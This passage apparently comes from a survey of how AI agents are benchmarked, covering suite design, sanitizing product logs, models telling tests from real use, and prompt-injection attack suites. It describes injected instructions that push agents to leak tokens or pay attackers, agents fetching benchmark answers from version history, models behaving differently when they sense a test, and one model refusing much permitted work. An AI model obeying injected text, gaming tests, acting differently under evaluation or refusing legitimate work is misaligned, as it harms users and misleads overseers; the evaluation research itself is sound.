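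That record makes a rigged leaderboard unlikely, but it can't rule out a bias of a few points, so results like those in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) deserve caution. Cursor's model led Claude Opus 4.6 by 61.3% to 58.2% on CursorBench and trailed it by 73.7% to 75.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, even though Cursor ran both models in its own harness. Either CursorBench measures something that matters to Cursor's users or it favors Cursor's model, and outsiders can't tell which. Harness work can also help other companies' models. Cursor attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's score to improved prompts and harness, according to Anthropic documentation cited in LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026). Epoch AI also lists CursorBench, but it takes the scores from Cursor, so its listing doesn't settle these questions.

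Meta also chose the tasks, harness and tests for Harvest. But none of the five models was Meta's, and the company was deciding which one its developers should use, so a biased suite would mostly have hurt Meta.

### Suites that must rank models as expected

Even a company with no conflict of interest can build a bad suite. One way to check a suite is to see whether it ranks stronger models above weaker ones. Jain applies similar reasoning to public benchmarks when he criticizes them because Claude Haiku sometimes matches or beats GPT-5 on them. This check can become circular, because if a company accepts only suites that confirm its opinion of the models, the scores can't serve as evidence for that opinion.

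Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, made the check into a formal rule and then tested how far it can be trusted. They also work at Meta. Their system uses an agent to build a suite from merged changes, run several models on it and revise it until it passes. The tested models get the title and summary of each change instead of a developer's prompt, and GPT-5.5 grades their patches by comparing them with the merged one. The builders first sort the models into tiers by release date and public results. A suite passes if

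$$r_a - r_b \ge 0.05$$

for every model $a$ in a higher tier than model $b$, where $r$ is the share of tasks a model passes, and if every $r$ lies between 0.10 and 0.85. If a suite fails, the agent may change which tasks it selects, how it presents them and, as a last resort, the pass mark. It may not change the grader or the expected order without outside evidence.

The rule may have made one of the five suites less useful. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, which was too close to satisfy the rule. The agent then replaced 81 of the 96 tasks with larger changes of at least 50 lines across three to six files, and the scores became 67% and 59%. If developers in that group mostly make small changes, the first result was more useful because it showed that the cheaper model would do, although larger changes may well be a better test of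 ability.

Shahidi and colleagues checked the finished suites with comparisons that were not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of new tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. Both differences were statistically significant across the five suites together, so the suites do not merely reflect quirks of the models used to build them. The researchers also shuffled results between models so that no true order existed. At most 1.4% of these simulations passed the rule within five attempts, so luck rarely produces the expected order. However, both comparisons again assume that the newer model or the higher reasoning effort is better. They can't show what the system would do with a group of tasks on which the older model is better.

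An early candidate for the fifth suite kept placing a bottom-tier model above a middle-tier one, and the team rejected it. A later version with more of the group's code passed, but the team had changed the list of models by then, so nobody learned whether the first ranking was right. In another group, the researchers handled a similar surprise better. When Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 under three graders and a check that ran the code, they put the two models in the same tier and kept the tasks.

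A correct ranking is also weak evidence that the grader works. Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code. It still ranked the models correctly, and the rule rejected it only because it passed nearly every run. With a pass mark of exactly 94 out of 100, the rule would have accepted it. Human reviewers found a different fault in a sample of 30 tasks. They rated five of 58 verdicts as wrong, and in all five the grader had failed a patch for lacking details that the task never mentioned. Such a fault can lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking.

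### SWE-bench Pro's public and private sets

Scale AI, a data company, designed SWE-bench Pro so that outsiders could inspect part of the test while the rest stayed out of training data. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI keeps two other sets private. One comes from different open-source projects. The other comes from startups' proprietary code, and Scale AI publishes results for it but not the tasks. Anyone can compare agents on the public set and check it for faults, while the startup set is closer to most companies' code. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a suite of construction-finance tasks, copies this pattern with 711 public tasks and 303 private ones that its makers score on their own servers.

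An agent may do much worse on the private tasks because it memorized public solutions or, in SWE-bench Pro, because the private tasks come from different projects and may be harder. Drawing both sets at random from one pool would make a gap in scores much better evidence of contamination, but the private set would no longer represent a different kind of code. Outsiders also have to trust the owner's scores on the private tasks, as they do with CursorBench.

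The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran several models on the public set with the same simple harness, Terminus-2. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with those the developers had published.

| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, Codex CLI | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
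| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by about four points in the developers' figures but trails it by about six with Terminus-2. Terminus-2 may disadvantage OpenAI's models, which all did better with OpenAI's own Codex CLI. Scores have since risen a good deal, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 80.0%.

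CAIS also found that agents could get the answers, and that some searched the project's version history, which still contained the fix, or looked for the corrected code on GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but it warns that the official copies of the tasks in Harbor, the software it used to run them, may still expose the answers. Two scores on the same 731 tasks can therefore come from a patched and an unpatched copy. Keeping a repository private prevents agents from finding the corrected code on GitHub, but they can still find the fix if it remains in the version history.

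### Suites released for others to run

Some companies and research groups have tried to publish tasks that resemble product sessions without publishing the sessions. The simplest way is to write new tasks on the same themes. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started from more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants, whose users had agreed to share them for research. They grouped similar requests automatically and had GPT-6.1 Sol write a short scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers then invented the files, emails and apps for 100 tasks. The topics come from real use, but the developers made up the details that make a task hard or easy.

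Koc and colleagues ran 19 models with up to five harnesses, for a total of 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). Across 18 models, scores typically varied far more with the model than with the harness, with a median spread of 47.9 points against 8.3. Among the five best models, scores varied slightly more with the harness, by 9.6 points against 7.9.

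An agent must meet every criterion to pass, so some scores understate the quality of its work. In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. It chose the right one in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, it failed only because it didn't name the files it relied on, even though the user had asked it to. A user needs those sources to check the answer, but one who only wanted a restaurant would call most of these attempts successful. Similar criteria about sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks.

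ShellBench also has conflicts of interest. Several of its authors maintain OpenClaw, an open-source agent that is one of the five harnesses. OpenClaw came third, less than two points behind the best, so there is no sign that it benefited. GPT-6.1 Sol's role is harder to dismiss, because it wrote the scenarios, helped screen the tasks for difficulty and graded the answers on 90 of them, while also competing. It finished 1.1 points behind the winner. Koc and colleagues plan to release 20 tasks, so outsiders will be able to check only a fifth of the suite.

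*说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, by the Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克, describes RealReplicaBench, which a team at Alibaba's international trading site built from conversations with its shopping and trading agent, Accio. The team extracted 200,000 workflows from about 1.6 million conversations, picked about 2,000 with the most commercial value, and kept 107 that it could reproduce and grade. In one task, a purchasing manager returns to some 300 emails and has to find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20, draft a reply, book a meeting and flag three messages that ask her to pay into a new account. All 23 groups of checks must pass. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 65 of the 107 tasks (60.75%), and only one other model passed half.

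Those results come from Pi, an open-source harness. Six models passed more than half of the tasks with Accio's own harness, compared with two with Pi. Accio's harness may be better for trade, or the team may have tuned it on similar tasks. Since the suite is public, a rival could test its own harness on it. The scores don't estimate how often Accio satisfies a typical user, because the team deliberately left out most ordinary requests.

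Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, tried to preserve the mix of requests in the original sessions. They started with 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organization used OpenClaw with tools, and turned 281 of them into public tasks. For each task, they rebuilt the files the agent needs, rewrote the request to make sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. They drew candidates from the sessions before applying the strictest quality filters, so that those filters could not change the target mix. They also reserved a minimum number of places for rare types of task.

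Lv and colleagues compared the 281 tasks with the original sessions on task type and the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for an exact match, was at most 0.0448. As with the JetBrains data, the result depends on how tasks are categorized. In a separate comparison with other benchmarks, the divergence in task categories was 0.146 for RealClawBench and 0.615 for SWE-bench. RealClawBench was also the closest benchmark to later sessions that had supplied none of its tasks. It therefore matches this organization's demand far better than the other benchmarks do, at least in the features that the researchers could count.

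The researchers tested 14 models, three times each, with the same OpenClaw harness. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 65.8% of the tasks on average and GPT-5.5 solved 65.0%, effectively a tie. GPT-OSS 120B came last with 42.7%. Applying the same method to the later sessions produced 34 new tasks, enough to refresh the suite but too few for a separate ranking.

The tasks may be easier than the originals even when the task mix matches. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that needed private services, confidential files or login details were more likely to be simplified or dropped. They also removed tasks that call for taste or judgement, because a program can't grade them. Since every request now has to make sense by itself, the agent no longer has to work out what a user meant by a pasted error report and the word "fix".

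## What sanitization removes from a task

Anyone who builds a test from private sessions has to delete the confidential details, replace them consistently, rebuild the task with fictional records, or keep the task private and publish only the scores or the method.

### One refund request, four treatments

Suppose Ana Ruiz asks an online shop on 28 March to refund the $140 she paid for a lamp that arrived broken on 3 March. Her brother Luis ordered the same lamp from his own account. The shop accepts claims within 30 days of delivery, refunds only the customer who placed the order, and requires a person to approve refunds above $100. A good agent finds Ana's order, sends a $140 refund for approval and leaves Luis's order alone.

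| Treatment | The request afterwards | What it hides | Facts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | [NAME] wants $140 back for a lamp that arrived on [DATE] | Names, order numbers, dates | The amount and the $100 limit |
| Consistent replacement | Mara Oduya wants $140 back; every date is 70 days earlier | Real names, order numbers and dates | Whose order it is, the 25 days since delivery, the amount and the limit |
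| Rebuilding | Tom Becker wants $180 back from a fictional shop with a $150 limit | Ana, Luis and the real shop | Whatever relations the tester copied |
| Keeping the task private | Outsiders see only scores or the method | The whole task | Everything, but only for the company |

After deletion, the agent can't find the order, and the verifier can't tell whether the refund went to Ana or Luis. Deletion may also fail to hide Ana's identity. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight anonymization tools on invented transcripts in Malaysian English. Each transcript contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as age and occupation. A language model identified the person in 96% of the original transcripts, in 45% after treatment with the open-source tool Presidio, and in 23% after the best method, which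 used Claude Haiku 4.5. The people in the transcripts were chosen to be easy to identify, so the rates for ordinary customers are probably lower. In Bahasa Malaysia, Presidio removed most of the original wording, but the model still identified 40% of the people.

Replacements have to be consistent across the message, the order database and the tool logs. All dates have to move by the same amount, and moving them by a multiple of seven days also preserves the weekdays. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each user in a set of shopping logs a random new ID, redacted personal details from free text and grouped times into coarse bins. This suits its test of whether an agent can infer what a shopper wants, but month-long bins would make it impossible to check a 30-day refund limit.

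Rebuilding hides the most, but a tester who overlooks Luis will write an easier task. *SynthCorp* (2026), which generates fictional company databases, gives much more weight to the links between tables than to the values in them. This is reasonable for tasks about finding and joining the right tables. In the refund task, the values matter too, because a $90 lamp would need no approval. Uncommon values are especially hard to imitate. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which the best synthetic-data generators recovered only about 40% of rare values.

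Meta published the method and results for its Harvest tasks and kept the tasks themselves private. A private task doesn't have to be altered, but outsiders can't check whether its verifier would also have accepted a refund to Luis.

### Privacy and repair measured on the same exports

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different treatments of agent traces hide a customer and how much useful evidence they keep. A trace is the record of requests, tool calls and results that engineers use to find out why an agent failed. A company may want to share a trace with an outside engineer without revealing which customer it concerns.

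The researchers built three data workflows with invented customers and introduced seven kinds of fault, such as a filter that selected the wrong customer's records. The main test had 240 runs, 210 of them with a fault, and the researchers exported each run in 15 ways. A diagnostic program read each export and could change up to two settings. The researchers then reran the workflow and checked whether its output was correct. To measure privacy, they used a matching program to compare each export with a catalogue of 32 customers. They counted a customer as identified if the correct customer alone got the highest score.

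In one run, the output should have contained 64 records belonging to customer A but contained 16 belonging to customer B. Redaction by text patterns replaced both customers' identifiers with placeholders, so the diagnostic program couldn't distinguish them and made no changes. However, a notification still contained A's encoded e-mail address, which the matcher decoded to identify A.

| Export | Correct output (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer identified (of 240 runs) |
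|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 65 |
| Redaction by text patterns | 140 | 225 |
| Removal of sensitive fields | 140 | 221 |
| Scrubadub (redaction tool) | 210 | 153 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Consistent pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 faulty runs needed no repair because their output was still correct. The identification count for the raw trace is low only because the trace also contains other customers' names, and those customers often tied with the right one. Pattern redaction removed those names but left clues to the right customer, who became easier to identify than in the raw trace.

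Comparison facts are statements, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer", that the company works out before it shares the trace. Pseudonyms let the recipient make the comparison instead. In this export, each pseudonym stays the same within a run but changes between runs. The two zeros are less reassuring than they look, because the matcher searched for exactly the forms of identifier that the pseudonyms had replaced.

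A different attack worked on all 15 exports. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could use a record count in the metadata to identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs. Removing seven counters from the comparison-fact export stopped this attack, and the diagnostic program still repaired every fault. In one workflow, pseudonyms also made it easier to recognize that two traces concerned the same customer and data.

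The repair results depend partly on the program that reads the export. The original program used the same categories as the comparison facts, so Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written program on 42 other faulty runs. It produced correct outputs in all 42 with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts, and 28 with each kind of redaction. In two of the three runs where it failed with comparison facts, the export left out a setting the program needed.

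The study looked at repairing workflows, not scoring agents, and all its data was synthetic. But a verifier for Ana's refund needs to make the same comparison between the person who asked and the owner of the record, and deletion would make that impossible there too.

### ThinkingBox

For Microsoft's ThinkingBox, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*) rebuilt confidential support cases as 507 tasks about five fictional organizations: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm. They invented every customer, employee, ticket and database row but preserved the relations between records. An order still has a customer, a payment, a delivery history and perhaps an earlier support ticket, so the agent can refund the wrong order or open a duplicate ticket, as it could in a real company.

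Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the same records. A language model plays the customer and reveals further details only when the agent asks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a guest who wants a quiet hotel room. The booking initially lists no special requests, and the support ticket is open. By the end, the booking must contain the guest's preference and the ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution.

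As in τ-bench, the verifier compares the final database with the one correct version, so the agent can take any steps that produce it. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks a requirement for the final message, such as whether the agent told the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability. In the other 477 tasks, nothing checks the message, so an agent can make the right changes, misinform the customer and still pass.

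Requiring one correct final state also narrows the choice of tasks. A shop might reasonably offer Ana either a refund or a new lamp, but ThinkingBox excludes tasks with more than one defensible outcome. Li, Ko and colleagues don't claim that their tasks represent the mix of work in any company.

Each model ran 20 times on every task. The table shows the average success rate and pass^20. Microsoft reported the pass^20 figure for GPT-5.4.

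| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are effectively tied on average success, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points. But Opus 5 succeeded every time on 241 tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 128. This difference matters more than the average to a company that wants to fully automate some kinds of request. The better model also depends on the kind of business. GPT-5.4 solved 68% of the hotel tasks and Opus 5 solved 50%, but Opus 5 did better in the other four domains.

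In about 80% of failed attempts, averaged across models, the main problem visible in the log was a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition from which the agent did not recover. Wrong changes to the records accounted for another 10%.

### TraceDance

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance built tests from 252,557 sessions with two agent products, Claude Code and OpenClaw. ByteDance kept the sessions private and removed identifying details before any research use. To build a test, a developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as retrying a failed job without reading the error log. A program searches the sessions for likely examples, and a language model confirms them. TraceDance then cuts the record just before the original agent's mistake and has another model write the next turn. In a refund session, the cut might come just before the agent paid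 out $140 without approval.

Three language models score the new turn from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average is at least 4. Nobody has to run the tools, so the method works even for sessions that used private tools. However, it tests only one turn. Turns that began with a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same situations, but some of the agents that began with a list might have made the required check a step later.

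The researchers built 107 benchmarks with 4,125 test cases. Nine models passed 26.7% of the cases on average, ranging from 22.9% to 33.5%. They passed 67.9% of the cases that tested whether they could write a valid tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required them to check something before proceeding.

These figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because every case begins where a deployed agent went wrong. Even of the failed responses, only 38.1% showed the unwanted behaviour. Most of the others avoided it but did not handle the situation well enough to pass. The source data is also imperfect, since two human reviewers both confirmed the unwanted behaviour in only 84 of 100 sampled cases. The automated verdict matched human judgement on 81% of those.

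Outsiders can apply the method to their own sessions but can't rebuild these benchmarks. Min and colleagues did not compare results before and after sanitization, so they can't say how removing identifying details affected the scores.

### Whether model rankings survive sanitization

No published experiment appears to have run the same agents on original and sanitized versions of the same product tasks and compared the rankings. The closest, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026), tested five older language models on the questions from eleven public benchmarks, with and without consistent placeholders replacing names and other identifying details. None of the benchmarks tested agents.

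The stronger models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, lost the most. On a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini lost 47 points while the much weaker Teuken-7B lost 22. Sanitization can therefore shrink the gap between two models. The effect may be smaller for customer service, since training may teach a model something about London but teaches it nothing about Ana Ruiz. The effect also varies with the task. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, no model got worse, and most or all improved. *Tau-Eval* (2025) similarly reports that anonymization barely affected sentiment analysis but clearly hurt the detection of fake news.

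OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from real use. The researchers removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used these replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the predictions had the right direction of change 84% of the time. Sanitized conversations evidently keep much of the information needed to compare successive models. But the live model had replied to the original conversations in a somewhat different software environment, so the study can't isolate the effect of sanitization. It also measured misbehaviour rather than task success.

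A company with its own logs could settle the question with a paired experiment. It would take several hundred product tasks and make up to four versions of each: the original, one with identifiers deleted, one with consistent replacements and one with fictional records. It would run the same agents several times on every version, inside its own systems, with the same harness and budget. For each version, it would first confirm that a correct solution still passes and that an empty one fails. For agents $a$ and $b$, the change in the gap is

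$$D = \left(S_a^{\text{original}} - S_b^{\text{original}}\right) - \left(S_a^{\text{sanitized}} - S_b^{\text{sanitized}}\right),$$

where each $S$ is a success rate. If agent $a$ leads by 70% to 60% on the originals and by 55% to 52% on the sanitized tasks, $D$ is 7 points. A drop that is equal for both agents leaves $D$ at zero, and the comparison survives even though the tasks have become harder.

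With 400 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the task-by-task value of $D$, the standard error would be 3 points, so the experiment could detect a change of about 6 points. The company could also compare the full rankings with a rank correlation, as Hardy and colleagues did for smaller and larger sets of the same tasks. In their data, a ranking based on 15 tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.932 with the full ranking. The company should run the original tasks twice to see how much the ranking changes by chance. It should also report results separately for tasks that nobody could sanitize. If those tasks favour one agent, leaving them out could change the ranking even when sanitization has no effect on the rest.

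### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Even a well-preserved task can give misleading results if the agent recognizes it as a test. The agent may then behave better than it would with customers, or more carelessly because nothing real is at stake. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

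Williams and colleagues found a much larger difference with GPT-5.2. The model classified as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of conventional tests, including SWE-bench, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. With new replies to real conversations, the rate was at most 2.6 times that of live traffic, so using production data removed most of the difference.

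Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on files and services that change. For about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it was wrong only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

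*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment. It summarized tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code and reran them with simulated users and tools. The best of the three models tested could pick out the rerun in only 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These models date from 2025, and the newer ones in *EvalDetectBench* may do better.

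When a benchmark reuses real sessions, the style of the earlier turns could influence the results. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model that wrote the earlier turns affected how real a conversation looked, and that rewriting up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the effect. This could affect TraceDance, where other models continue real sessions written mostly by ByteDance's models.

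Evaluators can't rule out that a model recognizes a test just because it never says so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in deployment, but warns that silence does not show that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in six open-weight models. Neither finding shows that recognizing a test changed what a model did.

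Production tasks help least with rare and dangerous situations, because ordinary logs contain few of them. When Souly and colleagues used their realistic environment for invented scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research, the models still judged the scenarios more test-like than real sessions. If a deployed agent would hardly ever receive a request, the request itself suggests a test, and better tools and simulated users can't remove that clue.

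## Attack suites

Ordinary tasks, public or private, test an agent's limits far less than attacks do. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 279 cases in which an attacker had tampered with something the agent would use later, such as its saved notes. Attacks on Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 25.8% of these cases. When the researchers kept the user's request but replaced the tampered material with a harmless version, they recorded only one violation, so a company that tested only the harmless versions would have found almost nothing wrong.

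### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

The usual attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the agent will read so that it follows them instead of its user's. The text may be a web page, an email, a document or tool output. A language model receives this text in the same stream as the user's request, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from information.

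AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) set the pattern for attack suites. It simulates banking, travel booking, an office workspace and the chat program Slack. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checks the final records and tool calls to determine whether the attacker reached that goal. A separate check covers the user's task. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs. Testers report three rates. Utility is the share of user tasks completed without an attack, and utility under attack is the share completed during one. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker reached the goal.

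Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the bill contains an instruction for the agent to send money to another account. The run can end in four ways.

| | Attacker fails | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| User's task done | The agent pays only the bill | The agent pays the bill and the attacker |
| User's task not done | The agent pays nobody | The agent pays only the attacker |

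The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would also have an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, but its low utility there would show that it was useless. Real agents can come close to doing nothing. In the tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but according to the logs, the agent had often put off payments when the request left out details. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification.

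Defences can make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's ready-made attacks worked on DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time. A defence called PIGuard cut that rate to zero, but utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A company using PIGuard would lose more than a third of the agent's completed work to stop attacks that rarely succeeded.

In some attack runs, the agent never reads the injected text. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran four small models on 36 AgentDojo tasks, with 2,592 attack runs in total. The agent read the injected text in only 1,089 of them. The other runs can't show whether the agent would have resisted the attack.

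### HarnessRisk and EvoRiskBench

Current models resist the simplest of these attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models on AgentDojo and found that a single attempt with a fixed attacker goal succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. Attacks succeed much more often on some newer suites, which also target an agent's settings, extensions and memory.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) contains 128 cases across six phases of an agent's operation: setting it up, adding extensions, doing routine work, saving information for later, taking consequential actions such as payments, and recovering from an incident. In each case the user makes a legitimate request, but material the agent must read contains an instruction that serves an attacker. In one set-up case, the user asks the agent to configure a search index and summarize three policy topics. The accompanying file contains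 instructions to put an access token in the settings in plain text and open the index to the whole workspace. A safe agent writes the summary, keeps the token out of the settings and leaves access restricted.

Across 14 combinations of model and harness, attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, while utility under attack stayed between 75.0% and 97.6%. The table gives attack success for the four models that ran on all three harnesses.

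| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 is the safest of the four models with Nanobot but the second least safe with OpenClaw. Part of that gap may be because Bai and colleagues ran OpenClaw at its lowest reasoning setting.

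With all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often during set-up. At that stage the user has already authorized a change to the settings, so the attacker only has to alter one value. Some attacks succeeded even when the model identified a risk. With OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 explicitly identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of the attacks succeeded, so both happened in at least 29% of runs.

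GPT-5.4 judged these runs. On a sample of 360, its verdict on the attack matched a program's verdict 89.7% of the time, so small differences between agents may come from the judge's errors. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts an attack as successful only when the agent's tool calls, the final state of the system or the operating system's event records confirm the intended effect. An attack does not count if the agent only agrees to leak a file, or tries and fails. The benchmark's 450 cases cover nine ways for an attack to reach the agent and five kinds of damage, with ten cases for each combination.

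Attacks succeeded in 37.46% of 4,050 runs. The rate was 58.81% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49.11% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.44% for Claude Opus 5. The choice of harness mattered less than in HarnessRisk, with averages for the three harnesses 5.41 percentage points apart.

Claude Opus 5's rate is low partly because it left much of the work undone. Its safety mechanisms often refused or interrupted the work, and it completed only 26.89% of the users' tasks with Codex and 30.00% with OpenClaw, less than half the rates of the other two models. With Claude Code it completed 73.33% and was still mostly safe, except against attacks that arrived over the network and aimed to destroy data or break the system. All ten of these attacks succeeded.

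The 37% figure covers only attacks that had worked in at least two of three trial runs on one chosen combination of model and harness, so it does not describe a typical attack. The agents were not typical either, because Kuang and colleagues skipped the prompts that ask a person to approve an action and turned off Codex's internal sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach. Their results therefore mostly measure how the model behaves when some of the harness's protections are off.

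### Switching protections on and off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what such protections contribute. They first looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 coding harnesses, or 400 combinations. They confirmed 205 implementations and could not settle 112 combinations, mostly for lack of evidence. Of the confirmed implementations, 109 are off by default, including 30 of the 31 read-only modes, so a company can't assume that a protection its harness offers is active.

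The researchers then built 23 coding tasks. Four software engineers designed them, drawing on proprietary products in their own fields and adapting two tasks from Terminal-Bench. Each task has a legitimate request that can be completed without helping the attacker. The researchers added misleading material to the project files, tool descriptions or outside services, but left the request and its success criteria unchanged.

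One task asks the agent to write a program that retries failed jobs and to do some maintenance and release work. The maintenance documents present harmful actions as required steps. Nine checks cover the requested work, such as whether the program waits correctly between attempts. Five others test for damage, including a purged job queue, a leaked build token and deleted recovery snapshots. All the checks are programs that run outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't alter them.

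The researchers ran the same tasks with each protection on and off, keeping the other security settings fixed. They used the model GLM-5.2 throughout and ran each setting ten times per task, for 2,500 runs in total. In the table, utility is the share of work checks passed, and attack success is the share of damage checks triggered.

| Protection | Harnesses compared | Utility, off → on | Attack success, off → on |
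|---|---|---|---|
| Review of permission requests | 6 | 95.4% → 77.1% | 95.6% → 29.2% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 6 | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Restricted file paths | 4 | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 6 | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |
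| Project marked as untrusted | 5 | 100% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 1 | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |

Each row has its own set of two to four tasks, so the table can't show which protection is best. Read-only mode, for example, had few successful attacks to prevent. The useful comparison is within a row, between the attacks the protection stopped and the drawbacks it introduced.

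Defenses disrupted the user's task most when the attack needed the same capability. In one network isolation task, the agent must install software from an online registry, and the installation secretly sends data to the attacker. Cutting off the network stopped both the leak and the installation. Of the 162 work checks that failed because of network isolation, 161 required network access. A rule that lets the agent reach the registry but not the attacker's server might prevent many of these failures, but the experiment didn't test one.

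Forbidding dangerous commands raised utility. Some of the attacks led the agent to copy a secret signing key into its report, which also made the report unacceptable to the user. About half of the additional work checks that the agent passed were due to the key no longer appearing in the report.

Several of the averages combine very different results from individual harnesses. Attack success averaged 46.9% when file paths were restricted. The restriction cut it from 100% to zero with Codex CLI and from 90% to zero with gptme, but by only 2.5 points with Qwen Code and not at all with Claude Code, where it stayed at 97.5%. The whole 20-point loss of utility for untrusted projects came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start. Attack success with the other four harnesses fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

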